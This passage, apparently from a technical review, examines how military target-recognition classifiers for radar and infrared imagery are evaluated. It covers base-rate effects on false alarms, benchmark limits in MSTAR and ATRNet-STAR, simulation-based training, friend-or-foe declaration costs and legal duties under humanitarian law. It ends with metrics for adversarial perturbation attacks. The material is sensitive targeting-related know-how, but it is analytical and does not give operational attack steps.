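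*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) explains why developers and operators of American threat detectors often disagree about the same equipment. In its invented example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It raises an alarm for 90 of these and for 5 per cent of the harmless items. A developer would be pleased with those rates, but only 90 of the 590 alarms, or 15 per cent, are real. Operators may stop responding to alarms when most are false. Cazares recounts how an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain in 1987, killing 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.

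Her remedy is to pass the 590 suspicious items to a more expensive scanner. In her example it confirms 88 of the 90 real threats and raises only 20 false alarms, so 81 per cent of the final alarms are real. Threats make up a much larger share of the items reaching the second scanner, because the first has already removed most harmless ones. The second scan adds little if both scanners mistake the same harmless items for threats.

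The alternative is a much lower false-declaration rate. If there are a hundred civilian vehicles per target, the classifier in the earlier example could mislabel only about 1 civilian vehicle in 950 for 90 per cent of its declarations to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low requires a large test.

### How many trials a class needs

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

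(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, 30 trials with a rate of up to 9.5 per cent, and 300 trials with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. To support the figure of 1 in 950, a test would need about 2,800 independent civilian vehicles with no false declarations. A developer may have 30 images of a rare missile launcher, and a classifier that identifies all of them correctly could still miss almost one launcher in ten.

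Small samples also make worst-class accuracy look worse than it is. If a classifier has a true recall of 90 per cent on each of 40 classes, and each class is tested on 20 independent images, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one class will score 75 per cent or lower. A low minimum is therefore a reason to test that class again, and a difference between two classifiers' minimums may be noise.

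All of these calculations assume independent trials, but successive radar images of one vehicle are not independent. Images from neighbouring azimuths show the same vehicle, with the same dents and accessories, on the same ground and usually in the same weather. If the classifier gets one of them wrong, it will probably get the next wrong too. The public MSTAR set has 17,096 target images, but Wise and colleagues count only 23 individual objects in it. One is the test object SLICY, eleven are T-72s and three are BMP-2s, leaving one vehicle for each of the other eight types.

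A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of images per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same vehicle. MSTAR's standard test contains 274 images of its one ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun. With an illustrative correlation of only 0.1, those images would count as about ten independent trials. A perfect score would then leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the error rate, compared with 1.1 per cent if every image were counted as independent. Even the 26 per cent bound may be too low, because the differences between ZSU-23/4s can't be measured from one vehicle. Testers can improve on this by reporting the number of distinct vehicles and sites beside the number of images, and by keeping all images of a vehicle together when they estimate uncertainty.

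### What happens when the reference library has gaps

A class can also fail because of what developers did for the other classes. Shaya tested this with ATRNet-STAR by leaving some vehicles out of the training images taken at the test angle. He divided the 40 civilian vehicle classes into four fixed groups of ten. In each run, he trained a network on images from two depression angles, A and B, and tested it at B. The ten classes in one group had 230 training images each, all taken at A. The other 30 classes also had 230 each, split equally between A and B. He did three training runs with each group as the one missing images at B.

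For comparison, he used networks trained on 230 images per class at A and none at B. The ten incomplete classes had the same amount and kind of training data in both cases, and only the data for the other 30 classes differed.

| Training angle A and test angle B | No class has images at B | Ten classes without images at B | Thirty classes with images at B | Images of the ten classes given one of the thirty labels |
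|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy in per cent. At a gap of 15 degrees, the additional images for other classes did little harm. At 45 degrees, accuracy on the incomplete classes fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent. In one run it was 2.7 per cent, about what random guessing among 40 classes would give.

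Average accuracy across all 40 classes rose at the 45-degree gap. If all classes are equally common in the test, it went from 22.4 per cent without any images at the test angle to (30 × 68.6 + 10 × 9.0)/40, or about 54 per cent, with new images for 30 of the vehicles. A developer who collected those images would see average accuracy more than double, while accuracy on the remaining ten vehicles fell by more than half.

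Shaya suggests that the network learns to use visual signs of the viewing angle as a clue to the class. During training, every image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 complete classes, so the network could lower its training error by ruling out the other ten whenever an image looked as though it came from that angle. This resembles the background shortcut, with the viewing angle in place of the grass. He didn't test this directly, but the wrong labels are consistent with it. At the 45-degree gap, 98 per cent of the errors on incomplete classes went to the 30 complete ones. If those errors had been spread evenly over the other 39 labels, 77 per cent would have gone to complete classes.

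These errors also make the labels of the complete classes less trustworthy. If nearly all images of the 30 complete classes receive one of those 30 labels, right or wrong, then about 23 per cent of the images given those labels would show vehicles from the incomplete group. The labels' average precision would then be about 53 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent on the 30 classes alone.

The experiment used one grouping of the classes and three pairs of angles. The benchmark's random division of images probably inflates the results for the complete classes, since only they can have near-duplicates among the training images at the test angle. The gap between 68.6 and 9.0 per cent may therefore be too large. The fall from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent is not affected, since these classes had no training images at the test angle in either case.

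An older system that matched images to stored templates made a similar mistake with vehicles for which it had no templates. Thompson (2006), in *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System*, tested it on two such vehicles, a 2S1 howitzer and an M978 truck. The system could withhold a label when the match was poor, but it labelled 96 per cent of their images taken from the side at a low depression angle as "BTR-70", an armoured troop carrier.

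Because a radar operator knows the collection angle, Shaya proposes that software calculate the gap between that angle and the nearest library image for each candidate class, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to include classes the network did not choose, because at the 45-degree gap the network assigned most images of incomplete classes to classes with perfect library coverage. Checking only the declared class would miss those errors. Checking all 40 classes would send every image at that angle to an analyst, unless other evidence had already ruled out the ten incomplete classes.

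### Which confusions matter most

Confusing a T-62 with a T-72 may make no difference to a decision to attack. Labelling a civilian truck as military can lead to an unlawful attack on it, and labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile can kill its crew.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an August 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), connects errors about civilians to specific legal rules. It is mainly about systematic and unfair errors that affect groups of people, but it also covers buildings and other objects. If a system wrongly identifies a civilian object as a lawful target, the error bears on the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives, and on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a system fails to detect civilians near a target,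 the commander may underestimate the expected harm when applying the principle of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Tests on pre-cropped image chips leave out any object the system did not detect, so a test relevant to proportionality has to start with whole scenes and count the civilian objects the system misses.

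A correct label may be only part of the evidence for an object's legal status. SIPRI distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons store, from those that are military because of their current use, such as a temporary command centre. A classifier can correctly identify a pickup truck, and so add to the count on the diagonal of the matrix, without establishing whether fighters are using it.

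Whether an error violates the law depends largely on whether those who planned the attack took all feasible precautions, and a negligent failure to do so can be enough for a breach. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) identifies precautions as the principle that bias is especially likely to affect. The SIPRI paper adds that unreasonable targeting criteria may be unlawful if they lead to foreseeable and systematic errors. Class-specific testing makes errors foreseeable. A force whose own tests show that a classifier mislabels one kind of civilian truck 20 per cent of the time would find it hard to claim surprise. SIPRI's analysis draws on literature, interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

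Confusing friend and enemy is an older concern in combat identification. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked out how an air defence system could choose labels to minimise expected cost. Let F and H stand for friend and hostile, and let d be one of five declarations that range from "friend" to "hostile". The expected cost of evaluating one aircraft is

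L = p(F) Σd p(d | F) c(d | F) + p(H) Σd p(d | H) c(d | H)

To minimise L, the system should declare "hostile" only if the evidence is at least a certain number of times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. This threshold is the number of friends per enemy multiplied by a ratio of costs, which is 9 for the costs that Ralston chose for illustration. If 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, there are nine friends per enemy, and the threshold is 81. With four invented sources, including visual observation and an electronic query to the aircraft, the system then labels 13 per cent of enemies and 0.06 per cent of friends "hostile".

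If 99 per cent of aircraft are friendly, the required likelihood ratio rises to 891. The strongest combination of results from the four sources is only 270 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, so the rule that minimises the weighted error never declares any aircraft hostile. It still marks some as "unknown, assume enemy", but its recall for the "hostile" label is zero. Readers could not see this from the weighted error alone, so a report should also give recall and the assumed mix of friends and enemies.

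The result also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, note that the harm from confusing hostile and friendly objects is difficult to quantify. Ralston expected commanders to rely partly on judgement. He also considered limiting each of the two worst errors, friend declared hostile and hostile declared friend, to 1 per cent. This avoids having to weight them, but with mediocre sensors the system then leaves a large share of aircraft unlabelled.

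### Monitoring errors without prompt labels

In use, an operator sees what the classifier declared but often learns the true class much later or never. One partial solution is to use the confusion matrix from earlier tests. Thompson describes a measure called reliability, which estimates how far to trust a label without knowing the true class of the object in view. If p(j | i) is the share of class i that received label j in past tests, then

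reliability(j) = p(j | j) / Σi p(j | i)

This equals precision only if all classes are equally common. For the military trucks in the 500-vehicle test, it gives 73 per cent, but the precision was 53 per cent because there were three times as many civilian trucks. An operator who knows the local mix of vehicles can correct for this by multiplying each p(j | i) by the share of class i.

If nobody knows the mix, the declarations themselves give some information about it. Let q be the share of vehicles that the classifier declares to be targets and π the unknown share that really are. With the same r and f as before,

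q = π × r + (1 − π) × f, so π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the classifier with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-declaration rate declares 3 per cent of vehicles to be targets. The estimated share of targets is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 1.1 per cent, and the estimated precision is 34 per cent. With more classes, the same method requires solving one equation per label.

The estimate assumes that recall and false-declaration rates are the same as in testing and that no new kind of vehicle has appeared. If haze or unfamiliar cars have raised the false-declaration rate even slightly, from 2 to 3 per cent, the classifier would produce the same number of declarations with no targets present, and the true precision is zero. Operators can watch for sudden changes in the share of each label or in the distribution of scores, but an increase in "tank" labels can mean more tanks or more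 mistakes. They can also estimate precision from average confidence, but only if the scores are well calibrated under the new conditions.

Even a small number of true labels helps if reviewers choose the objects at random. Suppose there are 100 targets and 10,000 civilian vehicles, with the same recall and false-declaration rate as before. The classifier declares 295 targets, 95 of them correctly. By checking 100 randomly chosen declarations, reviewers could estimate the precision, which is 32 per cent, to within about 9 points. Recall is much harder to estimate because the five missed targets are among 9,805 vehicles labelled civilian. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain, on average, half a missed target. If reviewers found none, the upper bound of 3/n would still allow about 29 missed targets among the 9,805, and recall could be as low as 77 per cent.

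True classes recorded only for vehicles that happen to be investigated are less useful than those from a random sample. If investigators check only attacked vehicles, their records can reveal civilian vehicles that the classifier labelled as targets, but few targets that it labelled as civilian. Reviewers therefore need to sample vehicles from every class the classifier assigned and weight the results by the number of vehicles in each.

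Reviewers can also be wrong. In the simulated missions that Wise and colleagues designed, a classifier first sees an image without its label and later learns whether it contained a target, as if analysts had examined it with information from other sources. This version of the simulation assumes that the analysts never make mistakes, which its designers planned to change. Real analysts may also defer to the software, and SIPRI warns that this tendency, known as automation bias, can discourage them from checking its output. If analysts see the declared class before they decide, their agreement with it overstates precision. Labelling the audit sample without seeing the classifier's output can reduce this problem.

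## Deep networks under new angles, scenes and sensors

Radar researchers began to replace hand-designed features with deep networks in the mid-2010s. Developers had previously chosen what to measure in an image, such as a vehicle's outline or the positions of its brightest points. Deep networks instead derive their measurements from labelled examples during training, which Zhou and colleagues describe as moving from designing features to learning them. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) reports that Morgan's 2015 network labelled about 95 per cent of the MSTAR test images correctly. Later networks reached about 99 per cent.

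The training and test images in the standard MSTAR test are nearly alike. Low error rates on it made recognition look close to solved, but they are weak evidence of how well classifiers handle larger changes.

### The ATRNet-STAR benchmark

More than half of radar ATR studies still relied on MSTAR when a team at China's National University of Defense Technology built *ATRNet-STAR* to replace it. A drone flying at 120 to 400 metres imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle (13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles). The images cover five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil), depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, two radar bands (X at 9.6 gigahertz and Ku at 14.6) and four polarisations, or orientations of the wave's electric field. The radar sends and receives horizontally polarised waves for HH images and vertically polarised waves for VV images.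 For HV and VH images, it sends one kind and receives the other.

Coverage varies by scene. The city images are all X-band and show each vehicle at every 5 degrees of azimuth, while the other scenes have both bands but only every 30 degrees. The woodland and bare soil scenes contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each one twice because the set comes in two coordinate systems. That leaves 97,375 distinct images.

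The benchmark has two standard tests and five extended ones. The table gives the best of ten networks on each.

| Test | Training images | Test images | Training chips | Best accuracy (per cent) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 classes | Random 70 per cent | Other 30 per cent | 68,091 | 96.4 | SARATR-X |
| Standard, 50 classes | Smaller random sample plus MSTAR | Similar images | 18,071 | 85.2 | SARATR-X |
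| New scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 33.6 | HDANet |
| New depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 22,520 | 43.1 | ConvNeXt |
| New azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 18,636 | 29.0 | ViT |
| New band | X | Ku | 27,711 | 89.2 | SARATR-X |
| New polarisation | HH | HV, VH, VV | 24,361 | 84.6 | SARATR-X |

The number of chips at 15 degrees is Shaya's count, because the benchmark's table appears to repeat the polarisation figure in that row.

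No single network achieved all of these scores. ViT, a vision transformer that relates every patch of an image to every other, was best on new azimuths but worst of the ten networks on the 40-class standard test, with 76.4 per cent. HDANet was best in new scenes but only fifth on the standard test. A developer who chose SARATR-X for its standard score would have had a network that scored 19.5 per cent in new scenes, 39.9 per cent at new depression angles and 26.4 per cent at new azimuths.

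The extended tests also provide less training data, which could explain part of the drop but not most of it. The best network still reached 85.2 per cent on the 50-class test, which had fewer training chips than any extended test and ten more classes.

Systems that must locate a vehicle as well as identify it also perform much worse when conditions change. Their best mean average precision was 95.5 per cent on the 40-class standard test, but 37.2 in new scenes, 33.5 at new depression angles and 28.7 at new azimuths.

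### Why geometry costs more than band

The X-band wavelength is 3.1 centimetres and the Ku-band wavelength is 2.1. Both are much shorter than a door or a cargo bed, so the same large surfaces reflect strongly in both bands. The direction those surfaces face matters more. A flat panel of width L returns a strong echo only when the radar views it within about λ/(2L) radians of the perpendicular. For a panel one metre wide, that is 0.9 degrees in X-band and 0.6 in Ku-band. A radar that detects the reflection in one band will usually detect it in the other, but if the viewing direction changes by 15 degrees, that reflection disappears and others replace it. Right-angled corners reflect over a wider range of directions, which is one reason some features remain visible when the angle changes.

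The depression angle also changes the layout of the image. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees, but only 1.4 metres long at 60. Layover moves the image of the vehicle's roof towards the radar by its height times the tangent of the depression angle, which is 0.7 metres at 15 degrees and 4.3 metres at 60.

A new azimuth brings other sides of the vehicle into view. ConvNeXt, trained on azimuths of 0 to 60 degrees, scored 36.6 per cent between 300 and 360 degrees but 26.2 per cent between 60 and 120, although both ranges border the training range. This is probably because the left and right sides of most vehicles are similar, so a view from 330 degrees is roughly the mirror image of a view from 30. The score was 10.6 per cent between 240 and 300 degrees, where the vehicle is mostly side-on.

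A new scene changes the clutter, and shadows from buildings and layover from trees change how the vehicle itself appears. Woodland was the hardest scene for all ten networks. ConvNeXt scored 4.2 per cent there and SARATR-X 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing among 40 labels.

The band and polarisation tests are also easier because they keep the scenes and viewing angles the same, so a network can still rely on the background. The polarisation test has almost exactly three test chips for every training chip, which suggests that nearly every test chip shows a vehicle in a position and from an angle that also appear in the training data. The score of 84.6 per cent therefore measures tolerance of a change in polarisation alone.

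Two of the ten networks used the phase of the echoes as well as their brightness. They did comparatively well in new scenes, scoring 29.7 and 26.1 per cent. The ATRNet-STAR team takes this as a sign that phase helps separate vehicles from clutter. On the new band they scored only 60.9 and 63.7 per cent. Phase depends on how many wavelengths the signal travels, so it changes with the band even when the vehicle and radar are in the same positions.

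### How far the random split inflates the standard score

The 40-class standard test assigns chips to training or testing at random. The radar recorded most views in four polarisations, so most test chips have three counterparts that show the same vehicle in the same place from the same angle. If the assignment ignores these groups, the chance that at least one counterpart is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. City images add near-duplicates from azimuths 5 degrees away. The 96.4 per cent therefore mainly measures how well a network recognises views that closely resemble those it was trained on.

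The size of the inflation is unknown. The data would allow a better test because the team moved the vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, so testers could keep all images of one placement on the same side of the split. They still could not test on a second vehicle of the same model, because the set apparently contains only one of each.

A classifier can be less accurate on vehicles that differ from the ones it was trained on, even within the same class. Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images of all ten MSTAR classes but included only one version of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2. Averaged over 100 training runs, accuracy on the T-72 was 93.4 per cent for the version in the training set and 71.6 per cent for the other versions. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80.5 and 67.7 per cent. These results cover only two classes from one collection, but they suggest that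 much of a standard score can depend on testing with the same individual vehicles used in training.

### Angle gaps at equal data

The official depression test uses a single training angle, so it does not show whether images from several angles would help. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles and tested each network at the angles missing from its training set. Every network trained on 230 chips per class, divided equally among its angles, so adding an angle did not add data. Each result is the average of three training runs.

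| Trained at (accuracy in per cent) | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

Where the two angles are the same, the figure is accuracy on validation chips that Shaya kept out of the training set. Across all 14 combinations, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

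Training on more angles did not raise the average score when the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle stayed the same. With a gap of 15 degrees, the average was 57.9 per cent for one training angle, 57.5 for two and 56.3 for three. Training on both sides of the test angle hardly helped either. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45, and one trained at 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Replacing half of the 30-degree images with images from 15 degrees lowered the score to 63.9, because the network then had fewer images from the angle closest to the test.

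A developer who does not know the angle in advance should still collect images at several. If all four angles are equally common in use, and Shaya's validation scores are used for the trained angles, the best single angle (45 degrees) would average about 63 per cent, the best pair (30 and 60) about 70, and the best three (15, 45 and 60) about 72. These averages probably overstate the benefit, since validation chips can be near-duplicates of training chips. The additional angles help because they shorten the distance to the nearest training image, and there is no sign that they teach the network to tolerate changes of angle in general.

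The size of the gap also only partly explains the scores. With a 15-degree gap, individual scores ranged from 36.7 to 72.5 per cent, with the lowest at a test angle of 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles. Geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. For the 2.5-metre vehicle, the shadow shortens by 5.0 metres between 15 and 30 degrees but by only 1.1 metres between 45 and 60. The shift of the roof grows by 0.8 metres over the first interval and 1.8 metres over the second. Layover may therefore explain the low score at 60 degrees, and shadows may explain why 15 degrees transfers less well than the middle angles.

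The experiment does not show what happens at gaps below 15 degrees, with other networks, or with much more data at every angle. The official benchmark allows a rough comparison on the amount of data. Its ConvNeXt trained on about 22,500 chips at 15 degrees, compared with 8,280 in Shaya's experiment. It scored 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, 45.1 at 45 degrees and 21.3 at 60 degrees, while Shaya's network scored 54.6, 41.0 and 22.4. The training procedures and test images differed, but more data from one angle seems to help at angles 15 and 30 degrees away and not at 45.

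### From simulated to measured images

Simulated images could cheaply fill in the missing angles and vehicles if networks trained on them worked on measured images. Early attempts still needed measured images for part of the training. Some used a second network to make simulated images look more realistic, and classifiers trained on these refined images reached almost 95 per cent accuracy. But the second network has to learn from measured images, and Camus's group had found earlier that it could not improve images of classes missing from its training.

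The main test of training only on simulated images is SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a public dataset from 2019 that pairs simulated and measured radar images of ten vehicles. Inkawhich and colleagues used it in 2021 to compare training techniques, and Camus and colleagues reprint their scores. A plain network trained on the simulated images correctly labelled 63.8 per cent of the measured ones. Accuracy rose to 91.1 per cent with the best combination of techniques, which added noise to the images, switched off random parts of the network during training and trained it to assign slightly less certainty to each label. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the best results to almost 95 per cent.

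SAMPLE was an unusually favourable test. Its makers had 3D models of the actual vehicles in the measured images and adjusted the models using notes and photographs from the data collection. The azimuths run only from 10 to 80 degrees. The makers also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated partner, which requires knowing the vehicle's class in advance.

Camus's team undid the alignment and added versions of the T-72 and BMP-2 that the 3D models did not match. The combination that had scored 91.1 per cent fell to 47.9, and the best of the ten techniques and combinations reached 49.2. Random shifts of up to 5 pixels in the training images raised the best score to 66.1 per cent, so position accounted for part of the loss.

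The team then simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles from 3D models found online. The T-72 model lacked its fuel barrel, the ZSU-23/4's turret pointed the wrong way and the truck was 40 centimetres too long. On the full MSTAR test, the combination that did best on SAMPLE scored 20.3 per cent. Training had converged normally, so without measured test images the developers would have had no warning. Adversarial training, which alters each training image to increase the network's error, was the best of the existing techniques, scoring 27.2 per cent, or 54.5 per cent with random shifts.

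Their own method, which combined adversarial training with domain randomisation, reached 75.3 per cent accuracy. Domain randomisation varies the simulated conditions widely enough that the real ones should fall within the range. The method gave each training image a random resolution, noise level, clutter level and position, and removed some of its bright points. Adversarial training added 16 percentage points. Randomisation added 7 points compared with a fixed clutter level close to the real one, and 25 compared with a badly chosen one. It therefore helps most when a developer cannot know the real clutter level in advance. Accuracy by class ranged from 95.9 per cent for the 2S1 howitzer to 47.6 per cent for the BRDM-2 patrol vehicle.

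By 2026 the same group had raised overall accuracy to 87 per cent with its Salsa simulator. That is about 12 points below networks trained on measured MSTAR images, but those networks train and test on the same vehicles against the same grass. When networks trained on measured images were tested on unfamiliar versions of the T-72 and BMP-2, they scored 71.6 and 67.7 per cent, while the 2022 simulation method scored 77.2 and 80.2. These results suggest that the gap is smaller than 12 points for vehicles the developer has never measured. They do not establish that simulation is better, because the simulated images trained a group of ten larger networks and the measured images trained a single network of an older design. The gap could be larger for cities and woodland, since MSTAR has only flat, open ground.

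### Range, daylight and weather

Infrared networks can fail after a change of range that would affect a human observer much less. The network that Safdar's team trained lost 62 points of mean average precision at 3.0 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond its longest training range. Over that half-kilometre, the number of light-dark cycles that the imager can resolve across a target falls by 17 per cent. In the observer model described earlier, this would lower a recognition probability of 94 per cent to about 88. Mean average precision and recognition probability are different measures, and the network's score at the trained ranges was probably inflated, but lost detail alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The network may have learned the sizes at which vehicles appeared in training.

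That experiment tested the network at a range missing from its training images, but not at a new time of day, because those images included both day and night. A network trained only on daytime recordings would face a different problem at night, when sun-heated surfaces have cooled. To measure this, testers would have to exclude from training all night recordings and any daytime frames with the same vehicle and position as the test frames.

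Season and weather affect optical images more directly than radar images. Snow covers the ground and part of the vehicle, and Project Maven, the American military's image-recognition programme, reportedly became much less accurate in snow. Weather also affects radar images by wetting the soil and vegetation. ATRNet-STAR cannot show how much this matters, because most of its images were collected between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain.

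### What training methods add under new conditions

Pretraining on radar images produces the clearest gains, which are largest where the test resembles the training data. SARATR-X has the same architecture as HiViT, a transformer that the ATRNet-STAR team also tested, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much SARATR-X's radar pretraining adds.

| Test (accuracy in per cent) | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
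|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 classes | 86.8 | 96.4 | 9.6 |
| New band | 70.7 | 89.2 | 18.5 |
| New polarisation | 67.1 | 84.6 | 17.5 |
| New depression angle | 31.4 | 39.9 | 8.5 |
| New azimuth | 22.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| New scene | 15.8 | 19.5 | 3.7 |

Pretraining improved every score, but accuracy in new scenes stayed below 20 per cent. Shaya found that SARATR-X extracts more class information from the background than ConvNeXt does, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

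Domain generalisation methods, such as HDANet, try to make a network rely on features that stay the same across conditions. HDANet scored 94.8 per cent in new MSTAR fields but only 33.6 per cent on the newer ATRNet-STAR scene test, which has 40 classes instead of three and surroundings that include buildings and trees. It was still the best of the ten networks on that test, so the method has some value, but its score on grass did not show how far it would fall elsewhere.

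Another approach is to build radar physics into the network. *SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each vehicle as a graph of up to 40 reflecting points, with seven properties per point, such as position, length and orientation. The arrangement of these points should change less with viewing angle than the image does. Combined with an ordinary image network, the method scored 31.8 per cent in new scenes, 37.8 at new depression angles and 27.1 at new azimuths, averaged over ten experiments. All three scores are below the best in the original benchmark. In woodland it scored 27.9 per cent, far above the 2 to 7 per cent of most ordinary image networks but level with HDANet. Xiong and colleagues explain that trees add their own reflecting points, which the method mixes with the vehicle's.

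Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, has worked best against differences that developers could identify and reproduce. Shifting images at random corrected for differences in position, and varying the clutter level at random helped when its brightness was unknown. Neither method can show a network a side of a vehicle that is missing from the training images. After testing all ten networks, ATRNet-STAR reported finding no good way to handle changes of scene and angle.

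### Whether broader data would be enough

The strongest argument for broader data is that the large drops in accuracy occur where the training data left something out. With all scenes and angles in training, accuracy was 96.4 per cent. In Shaya's experiment, training on only 230 chips per class gave 83 to 89 per cent accuracy at the angle the chips came from. The scene test is also harsher than what a developer with ample data would face, because the networks train on two open landscapes, one with only 11 of the vehicles, and are then tested among buildings and trees. A developer could add city and woodland images instead of waiting for an algorithm that works without them.

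In a five-vehicle comparison by Camus and colleagues, increasing the number of simulated images from 386 to 2,215 raised accuracy on measured images from 64.1 to 78.8 per cent. Developers can simulate images of a vehicle that nobody on the project has photographed, as long as a reasonable 3D model exists.

The random split weakens the first part of the argument, because the 96.4 per cent was reached with training that covered almost the same views, not merely the same kinds of scene. Collecting enough data also takes a lot of work. On the 50-class test, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. ATRNet-STAR took eight people six months to collect and sixteen people about four months to label and check, and it still contains no rain or snow. Adding data unevenly can also do harm, as happened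 with the vehicles missing from Shaya's partial libraries.

The disagreement depends on whether training in many scenes improves a network's accuracy in a new one. Shaya's results suggest that variety alone does little for depression angles, but scenes may be different. Angles lie on a single scale, where the nearest training image matters most, while a network trained in several scenes might learn not to rely on the background. Researchers could test this with Shaya's design by training on one, two, three and four of the ATRNet-STAR scenes, with the same total number of images each time, and testing on a scene left out, using only the vehicles common to all five. If accuracy rose steadily with the number of scenes, a large and varied collection could prepare a classifier for places missing from its training data. If accuracy stayed flat, each new area of operations would need its own images.

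## Deliberate perturbation since 2018

Collecting images from more scenes and angles can prepare a classifier for conditions that arise by chance, but an opponent who chooses the conditions needs only one combination that makes the classifier fail, however rare. Researchers have studied such attacks in overhead images since 2018, mostly by altering image files. Few public experiments have used real vehicles, and none has tested a perturbation against a working imaging radar.

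### The worst case over a permitted set of changes

A network's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct answer. Ordinary testing averages the loss over images as they come. To measure the worst case, a tester first defines a set Δ of changes that the opponent may make, such as altering every pixel by at most 3 per cent of the brightness range. For a classifier f, a loss L and N images, the worst-case loss is

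W = (1/N) Σi max over δ in Δ of L(f(xi + δ), yi)

Robust accuracy applies the same idea to labels:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σi min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xi + δ) = yi]

The bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if its label stays correct under every permitted change. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because making no change is also permitted. Nobody can try every δ, so testers search for ones that make the label wrong. If the search finds none, one may still exist. The search therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

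In the Lincoln Laboratory report *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) reserve the term "adversarial perturbation" for small changes. Such changes can have large effects because they add up across pixels. Suppose a classifier sums the 7,744 pixels of an 88 by 88 chip, giving each a weight of w or −w. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that harms the correct class, the total changes by 7,744wε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically changes by √7,744 × wε, or 88wε. The deliberate change therefore has 88 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. Neural networks are more complex than this sum, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

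### Attack success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack causes an error, but studies calculate it differently. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those 800. The 200 images it already mislabelled stay wrong. The success rate is 50 per cent if measured over the 800 images that were correct before the attack, 40 per cent if measured over all 1,000, and 60 per cent if measured over all 1,000 with the original errors also counted as successes. Robust accuracy against this attack is 40 per cent in all three cases, because the classifier still labels 400 of the 1,000 images correctly.

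Attack success rates can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order for a user who cares about correct labels under attack. If one classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack causes it to mislabel 450 of those, the attack success rate is 50 per cent and 450 correct labels remain. If another labels 600 correctly and the attack causes it to mislabel 240 of those, the rate is 40 per cent, but 360 correct labels remain. That user should choose the first classifier, even though the attack succeeds against it more often.

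Radar studies use at least two denominators for attack success rates. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, count only images that the attacked network labelled correctly beforehand. They calculate the rate for each class and then average the rates. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, attacked nine classifiers using 100 images that all nine had labelled correctly. This tests every classifier on the same images, but it excludes images that any of them mislabelled, which may be the easiest to attack.

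Detection studies usually report how far a score falls. Even a fall of 100 per cent is small in absolute terms if the detector was finding almost nothing before the perturbation.

### What the opponent knows and controls

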